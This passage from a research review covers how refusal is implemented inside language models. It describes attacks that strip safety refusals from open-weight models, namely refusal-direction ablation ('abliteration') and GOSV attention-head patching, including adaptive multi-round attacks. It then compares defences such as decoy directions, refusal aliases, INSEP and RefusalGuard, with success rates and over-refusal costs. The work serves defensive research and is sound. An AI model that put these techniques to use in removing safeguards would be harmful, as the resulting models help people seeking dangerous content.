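| Safety neurons | 72% |
| Detection and refusal heads | 75% |
| All three | 86% |

Amplifying any one of the three kinds of component helped, and amplifying all three together helped most on average. This supports the view that both heads and neurons contribute to refusal.

When the team chose the best combination for each model and made new suffixes against the edited models, the average rose from 43.2% to 70.7% (69.7% in the paper's introduction). Accuracy on four standard tests fell by an average of 2.0 points (1.7 in the abstract). Refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful rose in five of the six models, including from 31.6% to 48.3% in Mistral-7B. Chu, Sun and Weng call these changes marginal, but an increase as large as Mistral-7B's suggests some of the gain comes from making the model refuse more in general.

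### Whether attention or MLPs matter more

Siu and colleagues seem to contradict Weng and colleagues. They measured how much each selected sublayer adds to the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction. In all four models, the largest single contributions came from attention. MLP contributions were smaller and more spread out, and two MLPs in Qwen3-4B pushed against the direction. MLPs tended to write towards refusal on both harmless and harmful prompts, while several attention sublayers did so mainly on harmful ones.

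Both results can hold because they concern different stages. Siu and colleagues measured a direction near the middle of the network and counted only the sublayers before it, so they could not have detected MLPs that produce refusals later in the network. Weng and colleagues measured effects on the output vocabulary, which can miss an early signal that later layers have not yet turned into words. Attention could therefore supply most of the information that a request is harmful, and later MLPs could turn that information into a refusal.

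Weng and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. Attention's advantage in recognising harm was greatest in the early layers, which are among those Siu and colleagues examined. In the comparison with identical text, the MLPs wrote refusal most strongly past the middle of the network in all six instruct models, even where the final quarter's share was small. Resetting later MLPs undid the effect of inserted attention outputs, which also supports this order of events.

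The division isn't clean, however. The sets that Siu and colleagues selected contain 32 MLPs and only 13 attention sublayers, so MLPs also help build the direction in the first half of the network, though each may add much less than the few most important attention sublayers. Chu, Sun and Weng's refusal heads show that some attention heads also write along a refusal direction during the answer. Neither team applied the other's measure to its own models. Doing so would show whether the attention sublayers that dominate the middle of the network have little direct effect on the words of a refusal.

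## What a successful patching experiment proves

If replacing the outputs of some attention heads stops a model from refusing, the replacement caused the change. Chu and colleagues go further and conclude that roughly a third of a model's heads encode safety, which doesn't automatically follow. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reviews research on factual knowledge in which the layer where an intervention located a fact was a poor predictor of the best layer for editing it.

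### What zeros delete and what they insert

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing a component's output. Replacement deletes what the component computed about the prompt. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

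To isolate deletion, they replace the output with the constant a* that changes the model's predictions least:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[loss(model with output a, original model)]

Replacing a component's output with a constant removes all the information it carried about the prompt. The best constant is the one that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less, because the expected damage from a random value is an average of the damage from constants. Any extra damage from zeros is therefore due to spoofing. In GPT-2 small, on the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros for the median component, and 33.0% as much as the component's average output.

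Patching with zeros can also pass the usual checks and still mislead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small Qwen3 model to pick a country's capital from two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, and the effect carried over to new questions. Zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing. Those activations barely varied between questions, typically by 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53. The model needed this near-constant signal, but the signal contained no information about any particular country. A head that GOSV finds by patching with zeros might likewise supply a constant that refusal depends on, without carrying any information about harm.

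Chu and colleagues' replies are that perplexity stayed stable up to about 30% of heads, and that random values and averages from harmless instructions barely raised attack success. This is good evidence against general damage as the explanation. It is much weaker evidence that the heads store refusal, and the harmless averages may even count against that claim. They are constants too, so they delete everything the chosen heads had computed about the request. If the models went on refusing anyway, refusal didn't need that information, and the zeros and harmful averages must have worked through what they inserted. (The paper reports only attack success for these controls, so some of the low scores could come from nonsense instead of refusals.)

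### Pathways that ordinary prompts never use

Values from real prompts can also put a network in an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric proof. Suppose the natural activations are the points within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside that range, at a distance of 1.41. GOSV combines activations in this way when it inserts average outputs for some heads and leaves the others unchanged.

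Patching can put a model in a state that ordinary inputs don't produce. Grant and colleagues consider this harmless if the difference has no effect on later layers. It is misleading if the state activates a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary inputs, because the intervention then gives the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily an intervention can succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways were silent on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the network out of its normal range. They then trained interventions to change the model's choice between "he" and "she". For the three more detectable kinds of pathway, the planted units accounted for most of the decision in 81–100% of successful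 interventions. Checking whether the altered activation was close to natural ones did not reliably detect these cases.

Models without planted pathways gave more reassuring results. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons being outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of successes on a grammar task depended on out-of-range activity when Liu and Chen barred the intervention from the main directions at the final token.

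GOSV also optimises an intervention at the last token, and one of its four models is the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. However, it only chooses which heads to replace, so it has less freedom than training a direction. Liu and Chen's method could help answer the open question of whether GOSV's successes use abnormal pathways. They hold later neurons within the range seen in ordinary runs with the same output, then measure how much of the effect remains.

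### The Hydra effect and self-repair

Replacing a component's output with zeros can make the component look more important than it is, while compensation by other components can make it look less important. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. After they replaced an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the score of the model's preferred word. Late MLPs, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. For middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

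Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect with single heads on ordinary text, though its size varies greatly between prompts. If a head adds 0.5 to the right word's score and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. They attribute perhaps 30% of this repair to layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so dividing by this smaller measure enlarges what remains. When the head's output is replaced with zeros, this can even raise the right word's score, despite the head having supported that word.

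Compensation is one more reason to be careful with the negative results from zeroing heads. It also affects large sets. When GOSV replaces hundreds of heads at once, it may disable backup heads along with the heads they would have replaced, so some of the 30% could be heads that do nothing in an ordinary refusal and matter only when others are missing. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility belongs to the layer that has the effect in the intact network or to the parts that take over, but leave the question open.

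### Several sets can do the same job

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed the function perfectly on their own. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. The number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the network, but fell when the network had to learn several functions at once.

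Language models also have alternatives, though possibly fewer, because they learn far more than a few functions. Yavuz used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Setting 12 neurons to the values they take when the model is asked only for the country made it prefer "France" to "Paris". Across three small models, this worked for 28 of 32 questions. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the preferred answer.

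The two circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 share 96 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46, so the real circuits overlap about twice as much as random ones, even though the search penalised overlap. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. They distinguish their result from the Hydra effect because neither circuit is a backup that becomes active only after damage. But they ran each circuit with all other connections set to zero, so their result is open to the same doubts about unnatural states.

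The same components may also serve many tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit. Stable perplexity suggests that GOSV's heads aren't needed for fluent text, but it doesn't show that refusal is the only behaviour they affect.

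### A proof about totals and shares

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, prove that even a perfectly trained model can leave the division of work between heads undetermined. Their toy attention model has three heads and three input features. Head h multiplies feature j by a coefficient c_hj, and the model adds up the results, so its output depends only on the totals

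w_j = c_1j + c_2j + c_3j

They train it on two tasks that disagree about the first feature. The training loss is

L = ½(w₀ − a/2)² + ¼(w₁ − b)² + ¼(w₂ − c)² + a²/8

where a, b and c are fixed numbers that define the tasks. The loss is lowest when the totals are a/2, b and c, however the heads divide them. If a is 2, for example, the first total should be 1, and all of these divisions are equally good:

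| Shares of heads 1, 2 and 3 | Total | Total without head 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2, −1, 0 | 1 | −1 |

The three versions give identical answers until someone removes a head. Good performance therefore doesn't reveal how much each head contributes.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, in this toy model, gradient descent from small random starting values concentrates almost all of each feature in one head, and that which head it is depends on chance. Ablation would find the right head, but a second training run might put the feature in a different one. The model has fixed features that don't interact, so the proof doesn't show whether refusal is equally concentrated in a real network.

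Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it only has to predict or control behaviour. GOSV meets that standard, since patching the heads it finds also stops refusals on requests the search didn't use, and an attacker needs only one set that works. But the claim that a third of the heads encode safety is about the model itself, so it matters whether a different or smaller set would work as well.

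### Why 30% isn't a minimum

GOSV's loss has no size penalty, so a smaller set may exist. The ranking behind the 30% figure may also be partly noise. A head with no effect on the answer has an expected gradient of zero, but each batch of random masks still gives it a small random gradient. GOSV's optimiser scales each head's updates relative to the size of that head's recent gradients, so even small gradients can change its selection probability considerably. Over a long search, an irrelevant head can drift to a high or low probability by chance.

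### How much overlap chance predicts

The case for two separate safety pathways depends on whether the searches with harmful averages and with zeros share fewer heads than chance predicts. If two searches each picked 307 of 1,024 heads at random, each head in the first set would have a 307/1,024 chance of being in the second. The expected number of shared heads is

307 × 307 / 1,024 ≈ 92

or 30% of either set. About 95% of random pairs would share between 79 and 105. For the top ten heads, chance predicts an overlap of only 1%. The paper doesn't define its "overlap ratio". If the ratio divides the shared heads by all heads in either set, chance predicts about 18% for sets of 307, since 92 / (307 + 307 − 92) ≈ 0.18.

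Random selection could also explain why most heads with a high selection probability in one search had a low probability in the other. If each search picked 30% of the heads at random, both would pick 9% of the heads and only one would pick another 42%, so about four-fifths of the heads picked would come from a single search.

Repeated runs of the same search also need to be compared with each other. The table shows how to interpret some possible results for sets of 307 heads.

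| Shared by the two kinds of search | Shared by two runs of the same search | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| About 92 | About 92 | The searches don't settle on particular heads |
| About 92 | About 250 | Each kind of search reliably finds its own heads |
| About 30 | About 250 | The two kinds of search favour different heads more than chance predicts |
| About 250 | About 250 | Both find largely the same heads |

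Chu and colleagues report neither comparison. They average success rates over three runs with different random seeds but don't say how many heads the runs have in common. Even the second or third result would show only that two interventions work best in different places. The unmodified model might still have a single mechanism that can fail in two ways.

### Why averages from harmful requests produce compliance

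Harmful Patching reports that inserting attention heads' average outputs on harmful instructions makes models comply. This is hard to reconcile with work on refusal directions, in which adding the difference in means makes models refuse. Inserting attention outputs from harmful requests also caused refusal in two of Weng and colleagues' models.

A head's direct contribution to the refusal direction is r̂·(Wz), where z is the head's output and W is the matrix that writes it to the residual stream. Because this is linear, replacing z with its average over a set of harmful requests leaves the average contribution over those requests unchanged. At the end of the prompt, the chosen heads should therefore contribute as much to the refusal direction as before, on average. The compliance that follows the replacement must come from something else, such as the loss of differences between prompts or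 effects on later tokens.

Chu and colleagues' explanation is that the averages capture patterns of harmful content generation. This would make sense if the averages came from text in which a model was complying. The introduction describes them as "computed from harmful content generation", but the method section says they come from malicious instructions. The team also averaged ten times as many samples as it had instructions, without explaining how the samples differed. If some included compliant answers, that would explain much of the puzzle.

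Another possible explanation is that different heads detect different kinds of harm. Suppose each of ten heads writes 10 for its own kind of harm and 0 otherwise, and the model refuses only if some head writes more than 5. If the ten kinds are equally common, each head's average over harmful prompts is 1. Inserting these averages keeps the total at 10 but leaves no head above 5, so the model complies. However, the averages over harmless prompts would all be 0, so inserting them should stop refusal too. That doesn't fit the control, unless the models in it were producing nonsense.

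The controls may have failed because the search picked heads for which harmful averages, or zeros, led to compliance. Chu and colleagues describe no separate search for harmless averages or random values. There may be many suitable heads, since Weng and colleagues found that attention writes more against refusal than towards it. The intervention also acts on the last token during generation. If it continues as the answer grows, heads that oppose refusal at the end of the prompt could keep doing so throughout the reply. This seems the most plausible of the three explanations, but nobody has tested it on GOSV's heads.

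### Experiments that could settle the dispute

A full search with harmless averages would test the last explanation directly. If that search found its own set of heads, and patching them also stopped refusals, GOSV's success would be due more to the search than to anything special about harmful averages. If it failed, the inserted values themselves would matter.

Several runs with different seeds would show which heads are stable. Siu and colleagues did something similar for sublayers by breaking ties at random. The runs should also use different sets of requests, because research reviewed in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits for a single task can change with the prompt template.

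A control with random heads would show whether the choice of heads matters. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compares its circuit with random sets of heads of about the same size from the same layers. Keeping only the circuit's heads lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 0.28, while keeping only a random set lowered it by 0.65. The equivalent control for GOSV would insert zeros or harmful averages into random heads from the same layers.

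Researchers could test whether the heads carry information about harm by replacing their outputs on a harmful request with their outputs on a nearly identical harmless one. These values come from a real prompt, so they are less likely than zeros to disrupt the network. If the model stopped refusing and still answered coherently, the heads would probably carry something that distinguishes the two requests. If it kept refusing, GOSV's result from zeroing the heads would look more like the result for Yavuz's near-constant neurons.

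Adding a size penalty to the search's loss would give a better estimate of how many heads an attack needs. The penalty could be λ Σ σ(θᵢ), which is λ times the expected number of replaced heads. The probability of replacing an irrelevant head would then tend towards zero instead of drifting. Repeating the search with different values of λ would show how attack success changes with the number of heads replaced.

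Finally, researchers could project the chosen heads' normal outputs onto the refusal direction and measure how much they add to the gap between harmful and harmless requests. If the chosen 30% of heads supplied 80% of the attention heads' total contribution, GOSV and the difference in means would probably capture much the same mechanism. If they supplied about 30%, they would contribute no more than a random set of the same size. If they contributed almost nothing, or narrowed the gap, the attack would have to work by something other than removing the signal those heads write directly.

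## Whether open-weight models can keep their refusals

Anyone who holds a model's weights can suppress its refusals by changing its activations, which users of a hosted model can't reach. They can also make the change permanent by editing the weights, so that anyone who downloads the edited copy gets a model that rarely refuses.

Such copies, often called abliterated models, are common, and the original developer cannot recall them. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, cite an audit of public model repositories that found more than 8,600 models with altered safety behaviour. Over half were packaged for consumer hardware, and together they had tens of millions of downloads.

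### What the attacks achieve and what they cost

An edited model is more dangerous if it stays capable. Removing the refusal direction barely changed general-knowledge scores on MMLU in the models that Arditi and colleagues edited. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for three small models. Llama-2-7B's refusals of harmful questions fell from 100% to 20.7%, while its MMLU score fell only from 47.5% to 46.8%. Two Qwen2.5 models lost 1.3 and 1.6 points on MMLU.

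Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell more consistently. Arditi and colleagues pointed out that some of its questions, like those about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, resemble requests that models refuse. The drop may therefore reflect the loss of refusal more than general damage, but the edited model is less truthful in either case.

GOSV, the search over sets of attention heads, is about as effective as removing a direction. On AdvBench it got harmful answers from Llama-2-7B 92.50% of the time, compared with 88.65% for removing one direction. The gap is 20 of 520 requests, too small to rank the two attacks reliably given how often the classifier errs. The margins were narrower on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and fine-tuning beat GOSV on AdvBench for Qwen2.5-7B.

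So GOSV gives an attacker little that simpler methods don't already provide. It matters more to defenders, because several of the defences below work by making an attacker's estimate of the refusal direction inaccurate, and GOSV doesn't rely on such an estimate.

### How much risk this adds

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their method makes it slightly easier to remove a model's refusals, but argued that it doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning on harmful examples. Later researchers are more worried. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) ranks abliteration among the largest safety concerns for language models. Muhamed and colleagues warn that edited models could help people develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or produce child sexual abuse material.

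The best evidence for Arditi and colleagues' view comes from Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, who briefly fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on harmful data with and without defences. Afterwards, the undefended model's answers scored 0.727 on a scale where 1 is most harmful. With each of seven defences, they scored between 0.705 and 0.790. Anyone able to fine-tune this model could therefore remove its refusals even if its developer had used one of these defences.

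Removing a refusal direction is easier than fine-tuning, which requires harmful examples and some skill. Removal requires no training, automated tools now do it, and many users download a model that has already been modified. Muhamed and colleagues cite a controlled study in which novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate on dual-use biology tasks as novices who had only the internet. The study suggests that language models can help with dangerous work. But 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information despite the models' safeguards, so the study doesn't show how much more the models help once their refusals are gone.

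The two sides mostly describe different people. Removing a refusal direction adds little to what a skilled attacker could already do, but makes bypassing refusals much easier for everyone else. None of these researchers measured the resulting harm.

### Spreading refusal more widely

Most models refuse with a few stock phrases. Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected that such brief, uniform refusals leave a concentrated signal in the activations, which makes the refusal behavior easy to remove. They trained three models on 4,289 harmful prompts paired with longer answers. Each answer gives a neutral overview of the topic, followed by a refusal and the reason for it. They also included 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers to keep the models useful.

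Every candidate direction was tried on each model, and the attack used the one that removed the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent. The MMLU scores in the table are from before the attack.

| Model | Refusals after attack, original model | Refusals after attack, with longer refusals | MMLU, original | MMLU, with longer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 47.5% | 46.4% |
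| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.6% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 60.9% | 59.6% |

The attack also damaged the defended models more. Llama-2-7B's MMLU score fell by a further 4.6 points, and about 11% of its answers became incoherent. This helps the defence, because attackers want a model that still works.

Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals spread the refusal signal over many dimensions. They report as evidence that the attack reduced the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations by 37.8% in the original Qwen2.5-1.5B but by only 13.4% in the defended version. But they compared their models with the originals, not with models trained on the same prompts and short refusals, so some of the gain may come from the extra safety training. They also didn't measure over-refusal.

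Huang and colleagues found that removing the attention heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction makes models comply, so they tried to spread refusal over more heads. Their method, attention head-level dropout, randomly switches off half the heads in every layer while the model trains on refusals, so the model has to learn to refuse with many different combinations of heads. All the heads stay on while it trains on harmless requests.

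They applied this to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the trained models, harmful answers increased much more slowly as heads were removed. Attacks using specially written prompts succeeded 38–100% of the time on the original models, but at most 2% of the time on three of the trained models and up to 21% on Qwen2-7B. MMLU scores fell by no more than 1.2 points. Over-refusal rose by two points in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the other three.

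Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models resist removal of a direction. There is reason to doubt that they do, because even if refusal is spread across a hundred attention heads, those heads could all write along one direction. Ablating that direction would then remove all their contributions at once.

### Misleading the attacker's estimate

Anyone who uses the difference in means has to find the refusal direction before removing it. Truong's defence, called refusal aliases, makes the direction harder to find. It edits the matrices that write to the residual stream so that the refusal signal comes out as a small random vector, the alias. If y is a matrix's normal output, r̂ the refusal direction and a the alias, the new output is

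y′ = y + (a − r̂)(r̂·y)

For example, let r̂ = (1, 0), a = (0.02, −0.03) and y = (3, 1). The projection r̂·y is 3, so the new output is (3, 1) + 3 × (−0.98, −0.03) = (0.06, 0.91). The refusal signal along r̂ has fallen from 3 to 0.06. Later layers would no longer detect it, so Truong also adjusts the matrices that read from the stream, to make them respond roughly as they did before. The method needs no fine-tuning.

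Truong measured success with a refusal score, so the gains aren't percentages.

| Model | Refusal score after attack, undefended | Refusal score after attack, with aliases | Gain | MMLU before and after defence | GSM8K before and after defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.69 | 7.85 | 2.16 | 69.1% → 68.8% | 70.2% → 68.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −16.01 | −1.31 | 14.70 | 74.1% → 69.3% | 56.2% → 33.6% |

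Both gains are weaker than they look. If the score is the log-odds of a refusal, as in Arditi and colleagues' work, the undefended Llama model's score of 5.69 after the attack is a refusal probability above 99%, which left little to improve. On the same assumption, Gemma's score of −1.31 is a probability of about 21%, so the attack still mostly succeeded. Gemma also lost over a third of its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

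Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal signal in place and add a much larger decoy signal. They rewrite MLP neurons that contribute little to the model. Each neuron then measures how far the activation lies along the refusal direction and adds a decoy along a perpendicular direction. When the refusal signal is strong, the decoy grows roughly with its square, so the decoy is large on harmful prompts and small on harmless ones.

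Suppose that refusal lies along (1, 0) and the decoy along (0, 1). On average, activations on harmful prompts exceed those on harmless ones by 2 along the refusal direction and by 20 along the decoy. The direction estimated from the difference in means is then (2, 20), or about (0.10, 1.00) when scaled to length 1. If a later layer writes (2, 0) to signal refusal, ablating the estimated direction changes this to (1.98, −0.20), so nearly all of the refusal component remains.

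Muhamed and colleagues prove a general version of this, which sets an upper limit on the overlap between the refusal direction and the direction an attacker removes. The limit is the refusal signal in the attacker's contrast divided by the contrast's total strength, which here is 2/20.1, or 0.10. If the attack removes several directions, the divisor is the strength of the weakest one removed.

However, a small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives, so the experiments are better evidence for the defence than the theorem is. In the example, an activation of exactly (2, 20) lies entirely along the estimated direction, so ablation would remove both the refusal signal and the decoy. The defence works only if some refusal signal arrives separately, for instance from later layers, or if the size of the decoy varies between prompts.

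In Llama-3-8B, the decoys cut the success rate of the standard attack from 85.1% to 1.8%. The team had adjusted the decoys by gradient descent against a simulated attack. This adjustment was essential, since decoys in random perpendicular directions only reduced the success rate to 72.3%. Across models from six families, the attack's success rate fell from 66.5–90.7% to 0–8.0%.

The side effects were moderate. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.3 points. The share of harmless but harmful-looking prompts that the models answered fell by up to six points in some models but rose in Gemma-2 and Qwen3. A further edit that removes a direction linked to over-refusal raised this share in Llama-3-8B from 91.6% to 99.2%, above the original model's 94.8%. Applying the defence takes about two minutes on a single GPU, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defences tested, so even a website that hosts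 thousands of models could use it.

### Removing the difference that the attacker measures

INSEP reduces the difference between harmful and harmless prompts along the estimated direction. Brugere and colleagues measure this difference as separability. If each prompt's activation has a projection p onto the estimated direction, separability is

(mean p on harmful prompts − mean p on harmless prompts)² / (sum of the two variances)

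Suppose harmful prompts average 3 and harmless ones 1, with a variance of 0.5 in each group. Separability is then 2² / 1 = 4. If training moves the averages to 1.1 and 1, separability falls to 0.1² / 1 = 0.01. Shrinking all the activations wouldn't lower it, because halving them would divide both the top and the bottom of the fraction by four.

At each training step, the method draws a batch of prompts and picks the harmful and harmless ones that are easiest to tell apart. It re-estimates the direction from these prompts and updates a small set of added weights to make the two groups harder to separate. This alone could destroy refusal, so the training also rewards the model for keeping its original refusals and answers to harmless requests. A last term trains the model to refuse even when its answer has already begun by agreeing.

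In Llama-3.2-1B, the projection distinguished harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly before training, with a score of 0.997. After training it scored 0.488, where 0.5 is chance. A different linear classifier, which accounts for how the activations vary, still scored 0.999. The activations therefore still contained the information about harm, but no longer along the direction that the attack estimates.

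An attacker might instead remove the classifier's direction. This raised harm to 0.395 on the undefended model, less than the 0.540 from removing the difference in means, and to only 0.036 on the defended model. The direction that best distinguishes harmful from harmless requests is therefore not the one that best controls refusal, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' distinction between recognising harm and refusing.

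Some of INSEP's protection comes from ordinary refusal training. Removing the difference in means gave a harm score of 0.801 for undefended Qwen2.5-7B, 0.430 for the model trained without reducing separability, and 0.052 for the model trained with the full method. Refusal training and reduced separability therefore each account for about half of the improvement. This makes it more likely that extra safety training also contributed to the results for longer refusals.

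### Preserving refusal during fine-tuning

Users can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) studied how this happens using the refusal cones of Wollschläger and colleagues. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on just ten harmful examples, its activations on harmful prompts moved away from the original refusal cone, the cone itself shifted, and attacks succeeded more often.

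The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns small edits to its activations. It adds a penalty to the training loss for the part of each edit that lies in the space spanned by the original cone. In a two-dimensional example where that space is the first axis, an edit of (0.5, 2) adds a penalty of 0.5² = 0.25, and the change of 2 along the second axis adds no penalty. The model can still learn the task, but mostly in directions that didn't control refusal.

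Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report that attacks on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models fine-tuned with RefusalGuard succeeded about as often as attacks on the original models, and that the fine-tuned models performed competitively on the new tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, RefusalGuard lowered attack success more than the other methods they compared, on all three sets of harmful requests.

The penalty can't guarantee that refusal stays intact, because it applies only where the method makes edits, and Wollschläger and colleagues showed that a change perpendicular to a refusal direction can still alter that direction in later layers. More importantly, RefusalGuard and the safety circuit tuning that Yu and colleagues proposed are both fine-tuning methods, so they protect a model only if the person fine-tuning it wants to keep the refusals. An attacker can use another method.

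### Seven defences against five attacks

Researchers usually test a new defence on a few models and against one kind of direction removal. Brugere and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, with seven defences, five attacks and eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights. One removes the difference-in-means direction, another makes the affine version of that edit, a third removes several directions at once, and the fourth searches automatically for the most effective edit. The fifth attack forces the model to begin its answer by agreeing.

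Defences include INSEP and refusal aliases. ReFAT and ART train the model to keep refusing while an estimated refusal direction is missing. Latent adversarial training exposes the model to harmful disturbances of its activations. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breakers, pushes activations on harmful prompts away from their usual values. Booster aims to protect models from harmful fine-tuning.

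Measuring harm alone would favour broken models, so the team also recorded the shares of answers that were coherent, that addressed the question, and that didn't wrongly refuse a harmless request. Their combined score is

(1 − harm) × the lowest of those three shares × the share of the original MMLU score retained

For INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B, average harm was 0.075, the lowest share was 0.936, and MMLU didn't fall, so the score is (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1, or about 0.87. The table gives averages over the models. Refusal aliases have only seven results because the method didn't fit Phi-4's architecture.

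| Defence | Harm, average attack | Combined score, average attack | Combined score, most harmful attack | Models where it scored below no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0 of 8 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 | 2 of 8 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 | 4 of 7 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 | 3 of 8 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 | 5 of 8 |
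| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 | 3 of 8 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 | 2 of 8 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 | – |

INSEP did best by a wide margin, and its score fell by the smallest percentage (7%) when the attacker could choose the most harmful attack. Several other defences achieved low harm by damaging the model. With refusal aliases, Gemma-2-2B had a harm score of 0.007, but only 17% of its answers addressed the question. Latent adversarial training lowered Llama-3.2-1B's harm score to 0.003, but the model then refused about 87% of harmless requests.

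Mistral-7B was the only model that INSEP protected poorly. Its harm scores under the four weight edits were between 0.268 and 0.373, lower than the undefended model's 0.628 to 0.893 but still substantial. Representation rerouting kept its harm score to about 0.01, but only 62% of the answers were coherent.

INSEP also has drawbacks that the averages partly obscure. Over-refusal rose in all eight models and at least doubled in four. Phi-4 refused 10.3% of harmless requests before training and 21.7% after. MMLU scores fell by 3.3 to 3.8 points in Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-13B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, and held steady or rose in the other four models.

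The team that developed INSEP also chose the scoring formula and ran the rival methods, mostly at their published settings. Those settings may have put the rivals at a disadvantage, since Truong had tuned refusal aliases separately for each model. When Brugere and colleagues tried 100 configurations of each of five methods on Qwen2.5-7B, the best score for refusal aliases rose from 0.416 to 0.743, and the best for representation rerouting from 0.459 to 0.763. INSEP scored 0.864 without tuning. Even after tuning, representation rerouting still failed against the simplest attack, which removes the difference in means, with a harm score of 0.824.

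In tests by Muhamed and colleagues, representation rerouting cut the standard attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 85.1% to 1.1%, but on Qwen3-8B only from 90.7% to 77.6%. Brugere and colleagues found that it helped Llama-3.2-1B and did nothing for two Qwen models. Two teams found the same pattern in different models, which suggests the weakness is real. A good result on Llama is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on other models.

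Tests of ReFAT gave conflicting results. Muhamed and colleagues found that it reduced the attack's success on Llama-3-8B to 4.4%, but Brugere and colleagues found more harm with it than with no defence. Brugere and colleagues had rebuilt the method from its published description, so their version may be weaker than the original. The comparison didn't include decoys, longer refusals or head-level dropout. Results for those defences can't be ranked against INSEP's because the models, requests and judges differ.

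### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that depends on misleading an attacker has to work even when the attacker expects it. Muhamed and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knows about the decoys, removes the first direction found, estimates a new one on the altered model, and continues for up to eight rounds. To resist this attack, they used a version of the defence with eight groups of decoy neurons, which respond differently to different prompts.

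The attack still succeeded 65% of the time on Llama-3-8B with decoys, compared with 58% against representation bending, the best trained defence, and 75% against representation rerouting. The attacker did end up with a somewhat worse model. The model with decoys scored 5.82 out of 10 on a conversation test after eight rounds, compared with 7.89 for the original model.

Adding more decoys doesn't solve the problem, because the groups share a limited total strength. When the number of groups rose from one to four, an attack that removes one direction succeeded 27% of the time instead of 10%, while protection against the removal of 16 directions improved, so the defender has to guess how many directions the attacker will remove. An automated search for weight edits also succeeded 18% of the time against the single-group version, compared with 88.7% against the undefended model and 1.3% against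 the model with representation bending.

INSEP has passed some tests of this kind. When attackers estimated the direction from a collection of prompts that INSEP hadn't trained on, harm in Llama-3.2-1B was only 0.033, against 0.489 without the defence. INSEP trains only at the last token of the prompt, so attackers who also searched over the last five tokens raised harm to 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training at all five positions lowered harm to 0.133, but took more than three times as many steps.

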